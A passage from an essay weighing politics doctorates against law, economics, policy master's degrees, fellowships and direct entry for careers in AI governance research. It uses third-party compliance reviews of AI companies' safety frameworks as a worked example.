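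Gleave's point about mentors applies at least as well to social science. A programmer may find out in a day that an idea doesn't work, but someone studying why treaties fail could spend a year in archives on a bad question. The point about freedom also applies, at least to students with funding. But Gleave could assume that top computer science departments have many leading AI researchers, whereas far fewer political scientists specialise in AI. A student could easily end up with a supervisor who is an excellent scholar of nuclear weapons but can't tell whether a claim about AI is plausible.

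Some of the objections are weaker in governance. The forum writer complains that universities lack the computing power to study the largest models, but most policy research needs very little. The writer also says that machine learning employers care about good work and not degrees, but accepts that a doctorate can give people more credibility in governance. But distance from decisions is probably a worse problem in governance, because advice on a bill is useless after the vote, while a safety technique may still work if a company finds it two years later.

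Commenting on the post by Gleave and colleagues, one reader objected that many programmes teach bad methods and reward writing that sounds clever over writing that is clear. Gleave agreed that students should avoid supervisors who do this, but said that even a mediocre programme drills people in basics such as comparing a result with a baseline and reporting how uncertain it is. He added that most people he knew with flawed supervisors had become decent researchers, though he admitted that this could be because universities had selected able people.

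### Starting in autumn 2027

A student who starts a British doctorate in autumn 2027 will probably finish in 2030 or 2031. A student who starts an American one at the same time and takes the median six years will finish in 2033. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both students would be in their first year at that point, and the one in the American program would still be taking classes.

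OpenAI may miss its target, and a system that is good at AI research may be worse at studying politics. But the value of the degree depends heavily on timing. Gleave and his co-authors estimate that it takes about five years to become a research lead. They consider this training unattractive if transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution) is likely within five years, and much better if it is ten years away. If transformative AI arrived in 2037, the British graduate would have had six or seven years to use the training and the American four. If it arrived in 2032, the American would still be writing the thesis.

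Important decisions may also come well before 2033, too early for a doctoral title earned that year to help anyone influence them. Legislators are already writing the first AI laws, and early rules and institutions can be hard to change.

Good research judgement, by contrast, may become more valuable, at least for a while. Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and published the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. If a model can read three hundred papers and run the statistics in an afternoon, a person who knows which question to ask and can spot a wrong answer will get much more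 done than before.

Supervisors and examiners try to teach this kind of judgement, but so do good managers at research nonprofits. The models may also match human judgement by 2033. Students who leave all the reading and coding to a model may never develop the judgement, because people largely acquire it by doing such work badly and hearing what was wrong with it.

Students can reduce the risk by doing useful work before they graduate, as Ding did. A thesis made up of separate papers helps, because they can publish each one when it is ready, along with a short version for officials. Many universities also let students take leave, which they could use to do a fellowship or work in government.

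Students can also quit. Before starting, the forum writer planned to reconsider after a while, and they left when they found that the work was making them unhappy and no longer seemed likely to matter. They think many more students should do the same. Students who quit an American programme can more easily leave with a qualification, because universities often award a master's degree along the way. According to NCSES, 49% of people who received political science doctorates in 2024 also had a master's from the same university. A British student who leaves after two years may have only the papers they have written.

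## Law, economics, policy master's degrees and direct entry

People who decide against a politics doctorate can study law or economics, take a policy master's degree, or look for a job in the field straight away. These choices are easier to compare through a specific research question: how should a government require outside checks on whether AI developers follow their own safety policies?

### One question, five kinds of training

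*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines a voluntary version of these checks. By May 2025, twelve companies had published a safety framework, a policy for keeping severe risks from their models to an acceptable level. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company follows its framework, and its own board may not know either. In a compliance review, an independent firm checks whether the company followed its framework but doesn't judge whether the framework is good enough. A government that made such reviews compulsory would face the problems described in the paper and several others.

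A lawyer would probably start with the wording. Anthropic's framework stated that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. A company can't break a promise like that, so a reviewer has nothing to check. Homewood and colleagues suggest naming the conditions that would trigger a consultation. For a compulsory scheme, a lawyer would also work out which developers the law covers, who may read the report and what happens to a company that fails. They would notice that staff may tell a reviewer less because a review can create evidence for a lawsuit if it shows that managers knew about a danger and did nothing. But a lawyer could write an excellent clause and overlook how companies would adapt to it.

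An economist would see that if the law punishes companies for breaking their own policies, their cheapest response is to promise less. The government may therefore need to set minimum standards too. An economist would also ask who pays the reviewer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer earns $3 million a year from a client, expects to keep the client for five years, and would lose it by giving it a bad report. If the reviewer passes a client that should have failed and someone later exposes this, it loses $50 million of other business. The false pass preserves $15 million of income, so it is profitable on average if the chance of exposure is below 30%. If a regulator chose the reviewer and paid it from a levy on the industry, the reviewer would lose no income by reporting honestly. However, nobody knows the real chance of exposure, and the economist may not ask whether the companies'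 promises are clear enough to check.

A political scientist would ask whether the government would enforce the law. Large developers can lobby for weak rules, and a regulator that relies on them for information may go easy on them. Independent reviews are already common in finance, aviation and nuclear power, so a political scientist could study why some governments enforced them strictly and others didn't. They would also recognise a problem of trust between rivals. Some AI companies set their precautions partly by what competitors release, so a credible review could reduce the pressure to hurry by reassuring one company that another isn't cutting corners. But a political scientist may not know which of a company's internal records would show whether it is.

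A technical researcher would ask for the logs of a safety test, which show whether the people responsible ran it, on which version of the model, and whether they did so before the release. An organisation chart shows only who was responsible. But reviewers with more access can also leak more information. Homewood and colleagues give the example of an Amazon Web Services insider who found a weakness during a security review and later used it to get into the bank Capital One's stored data. A technical researcher could design safe access to the logs, but might underestimate how reluctant employees are to report a problem that could delay a release and lower the value of their shares.

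Someone with policy experience would want to know which agency would run the scheme and whether it could hire people who understand the logs. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Jonas Freund of GovAI and his co-authors argue for outside auditors partly so that the public doesn't have to rely entirely on the government's expertise. An official would also find the range of options from Homewood and colleagues useful. In the cheapest, a big accounting firm occasionally reads documents about how the company is organised, and the company announces that a review took place. In the most thorough, accountants and AI specialists examine technical systems every year, and the company delays some decisions until it complies in the most important areas. An official might settle for the cheapest option because it can pass this year, but a superficial review could be worse than none if the public trusts it.

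The paper's fourteen authors had most of these kinds of training between them. The lead author, Aidan Homewood, has a bachelor's degree in mathematics and had advised policymakers in New Zealand, according to his GovAI staff page. Sophie Williams had worked for Britain's financial regulator. Of the others, Freund (then publishing as Jonas Schuett) had trained in law, Dreksler in psychology and Garfinkel in international relations.

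One paper compared six kinds of firm that could carry out reviews and found at least one serious gap in each. Accounting firms, for example, know how to run a review but know little about advanced AI, while firms that test AI models have the opposite problem. The paper suggests using two kinds of firm together. Research teams can fill their own gaps in the same way, so the value of adding a political scientist depends on who is already on the team.

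### Law and economics

Three years of law school prepare an American student for research on liability, regulators' powers, and AI companies' obligations under new statutes. Before finishing his doctorate in law at Frankfurt, Freund had advised the British government on AI regulation, interned on Google DeepMind's policy team and helped found the Institute for Law and AI, according to his GovAI staff page, *Jonas Schuett*.

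Lawyers can also work for regulators, legislatures, companies and law firms. *US Policy Master's Degrees*, a guide by people who had worked on policy in Washington, cites a survey of congressional staff in which 13% had a law degree and only 2% a PhD. It says law school makes sense for people who can get into a top one, would enjoy the subject and want a well-paid profession to fall back on. The main weakness of legal training for a researcher is that students learn to argue from existing rules but get little practice in measuring their effects. In the United States, students spend much of the first year on court cases, which is a slow way to prepare for writing about AI policy.

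Economics suits research on jobs, growth, competition and incentives. A master's takes one or two years, and an American doctorate usually takes five or six, about as long as one in politics. Sam Manning of GovAI took the master's route. He and his co-authors combined data on how many people companies employ in each occupation with estimates of how far language models could help with that occupation's tasks. GovAI reports that at the average American company in the study, 17% of the workforce's tasks were directly exposed to language models, rising to 47% if the company partly built the models into its other software.

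GovAI planned to hire more people in 2026 for its work on AI's economic effects. Economists can also find jobs in universities, finance ministries, central banks and technology companies, and most of these jobs don't depend on AI governance staying well funded. But economists need data, and there is very little on the dangers that worry many AI governance researchers most, such as a catastrophic accident that hasn't happened yet. Economists may therefore prefer questions about wages to more important ones about disasters.

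### The policy master's degree

A policy master's is much quicker than a doctorate. Most of the leading American programmes take two years, but some take nine months, and students in Washington often work part-time while studying. Policy students learn how government works, meet people who work in it and practise writing short memos. The degree therefore suits applied research, such as comparing options for an AI bill, and can lead to jobs in think tanks and government.

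John Lidiard, another author of the paper on compliance reviews, took this route. According to GovAI's page *John Lidiard*, he has a bachelor's in English and a master's in international security, and he worked as a technology adviser in the British government. There he helped the AI Security Institute test whether people could misuse AI models.

Admission to a policy master's program is fairly easy by the standards of graduate school. *US Policy Master's Degrees* puts acceptance rates at 15% to 50% for the top schools and lists tuition at about $31,000 to $66,000 a year. Two years could therefore cost $132,000 in tuition alone, though many students get financial aid. American doctoral students usually pay no tuition, so a doctorate is cheaper for someone with little money, ignoring lost earnings.

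One reason to get a job before starting a master's is that employers will sometimes pay for the degree. A British civil servant who had paid for their own wrote in *What type of Master's is best for AI policy work* that the Civil Service will fund one if an employee has a reasonable business case. People also often discover what they want to study by working. Orsolya Dobe, for instance, worked on AI policy at the OECD and did a GovAI fellowship before starting a master's in public policy at Oxford, according to Oxford Martin School's *Orsolya Dobe*.

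The main weakness of a policy master's as preparation for a research career is that students do little original research. They may leave with a few good memos and a group project for an outside client, whereas a doctoral student leaves with a thesis and perhaps several papers. The degree is most useful to someone who can already do research and wants to understand government, or who plans to learn research in their next job.

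### How advisers have ranked the degrees

The advice used to put more weight on elite universities. *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, an 80,000 Hours career profile from about December 2021, recommended machine learning above everything else for people who could get into a top-ten computer science department. For everyone else, it recommended law at Yale or Harvard, international relations for those who wanted to do research, and strategic studies for those who wanted to put policy into practice. A future researcher who couldn't get into a top-ten department could reasonably have read this as advice to study international relations.

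The advisers thought only a handful of researchers were working on the long-term questions at that time. They wrote that, until shortly before then, it had been very hard to become such a researcher without quickly joining roughly the top thirty people in the field. Mentors and junior jobs were scarce, so a place at a famous university was one of the few ways to get training and show ability.

People working in Washington were already more sceptical of doctorates. In the early 2020s they advised that a shorter graduate degree followed by several years of policy work was often better than an American PhD, because the PhD took so long. They thought more highly of British PhDs, which are shorter. They considered law degrees very useful in Congress but a poor choice for someone set on think-tank research.

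80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy*, which includes a quotation from July 2023, lists law, policy, international relations and machine learning without ranking them. By June 2026, 80,000 Hours was telling would-be researchers that research experience matters most and that no single background is necessary. In *US policy master's degrees*, it advises that a policy master's often has the best balance of benefits and costs, but this advice is for policy careers in general, many of which involve no research. The page also repeats the text of the guide by the Washington policy workers, so it isn't a second opinion.

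The change makes sense because a newcomer can now show ability by publishing a good paper or doing well in a fellowship. But the old advice was right that technical knowledge is valuable. Nitarshan Rajkumar, for example, was an AI researcher before he advised a British minister and co-founded the AI Security Institute, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*.

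### Direct entry

Markus Anderljung and Helen Toner both entered AI governance without a doctorate. Anderljung has a bachelor's and a master's in the history and philosophy of science from Cambridge, according to his interviewer at 80,000 Hours. He worked as a consultant at EY in Sweden before joining GovAI, and later became a vice-chair for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI. Rajkumar and Marta Ziosi, whom the AI Standards Hub lists as a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford, were also vice-chairs. The European Commission evidently accepted people with quite different qualifications for the same job.

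Helen Toner worked in consulting, then at GiveWell, which recommends charities, and then at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. She moved to Beijing to study Chinese AI, then helped build the think tank CSET when it was founded, and is now its executive director. Her current biography, CSET's *Helen Toner*, lists a bachelor's in chemical engineering and a master's in security studies. An older one, ChinaFile's *Helen Toner*, lists the bachelor's and a diploma in languages but no master's, although she was already CSET's director of strategy. She therefore probably finished the master's after she had a senior job in the field.

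These two careers show that people can reach the top of the field without a doctorate, but like those of Dafoe, Garfinkel and Ding, they are weak evidence of anyone else's chances. Marie Buhl is a more ordinary example. She had a bachelor's in philosophy, politics and economics, spent a winter as a GovAI fellow studying how developers could show that their systems are safe, and became an analyst at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, according to IAPS's *Marie Buhl*.

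Fellowships like Buhl's are hard to get. In 2025, GovAI received about 18,000 applications and hosted 81 people on its three-month Seasonal Fellowships, or one for every 220 applications. (Garfinkel's introduction to the same report gives 74 people.) Applications had almost doubled in a year, but the number of fellows had more than doubled, so the odds may have improved slightly. The ERA fellowship in Cambridge is about as selective, with an admission rate of 0.5% according to *Awards & Fellowships*, a web page by a doctoral student who won a place in 2026.

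GovAI reports that about 60% of its alumni were in a longer-term AI governance role a year after their fellowship. Most of the others went on to graduate study, temporary jobs or work in other fields, which may have been what some of them wanted.

But GovAI picked these people from a very large pool, and many would have found jobs anyway. If 40% of the applicants whom GovAI narrowly rejected also had a longer-term role a year later (an invented figure), the fellowship would have raised the chance of having one by only about 20 percentage points. Some fellows also had years of academic training. Michael Bennett lectured in philosophy from 2019 to 2024 and became a GovAI fellow in 2025, according to his website, *Michael Bennett*. A job he got afterwards would be poor evidence that a new graduate could skip the doctorate.

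Some people need more than one fellowship. Among 647 current and former fellows of nine AI safety and governance programmes, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship, and 11.1% had done one afterwards. At ERA, 20.2% had gone on to another. These figures are probably too low, because some fellows were still in their first placement. Two placements take far less time than a degree, but the fellow may have to move cities and live with the uncertainty of short contracts.

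### Think tanks and AI companies

Think tanks differ widely in how much they value doctorates. The best count comes from Daniel Drezner's book *The Ideas Industry* (2017), which the guide *US Policy Master's Degrees* quotes. In a representative group of American think tanks, 53% of scholars had PhDs at those founded before 1960, 23% at those founded between 1960 and 1980, and 13% at those founded later. The count is at least nine years old and covers every policy subject, so it is only a rough guide to AI think tanks.

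The history of think tanks helps explain the difference. *Devaluing the Think Tank* (Troy, 2012) recounts how early think tanks copied universities and kept their distance from politics. In 1971, the American Enterprise Institute sent Congress a study of a supersonic aircraft a few days after the Senate had voted against funding the plane. When the institute's president explained that it hadn't wanted to affect the result, two congressional aides found this absurd. They went on to help create the Heritage Foundation, which set out to influence such votes. A think tank that wants to publish in time to influence a vote has less reason to insist on academic training.

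An AI organisation's founding date isn't a reliable guide to its staff's qualifications. GovAI is only ten years old, but six of its eleven senior researchers have doctorates, about the same share as at the oldest think tanks. Zoe Williams, who has at times been acting co-director of IAPS, has only one listed degree, a bachelor's in statistics and psychology. She had previously managed analytics and product teams in the technology industry, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Zoe Williams*.

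AI companies don't necessarily require a politics degree either. Toby Shevlane, who works on governance at Google DeepMind, studied law at Cambridge and then took a master's in evaluating social policy. Shevlane's doctoral research at Oxford was on the risks of AI spreading and used OpenAI's release of GPT-2 and GPT-3 as case studies, according to the personal website *Toby Shevlane*. An AI company would care about that topic, and Shevlane also worked part-time at GovAI during the doctorate.

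Company researchers can see test results and plans that outsiders can't, and can talk to the people who make the decisions. But Homewood and colleagues point out that even employees may not know whether their company follows its safety framework. Companies can stop staff from publishing confidential information, so a researcher may do important work that no future employer can read.

Researchers at think tanks can usually publish more, but some have to support a political position. A former communications chief at the Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democratic Party, told a reporter in 2008, "Others strive to be objective, we don't." Even at a neutral think tank, researchers often have to judge AI companies by what the companies choose to release. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Freund and his co-authors propose giving independent experts secure access to companies' private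 information. If developers agree, more researchers will be able to see this information without working for the companies, though they will probably have to keep much of what they find secret.
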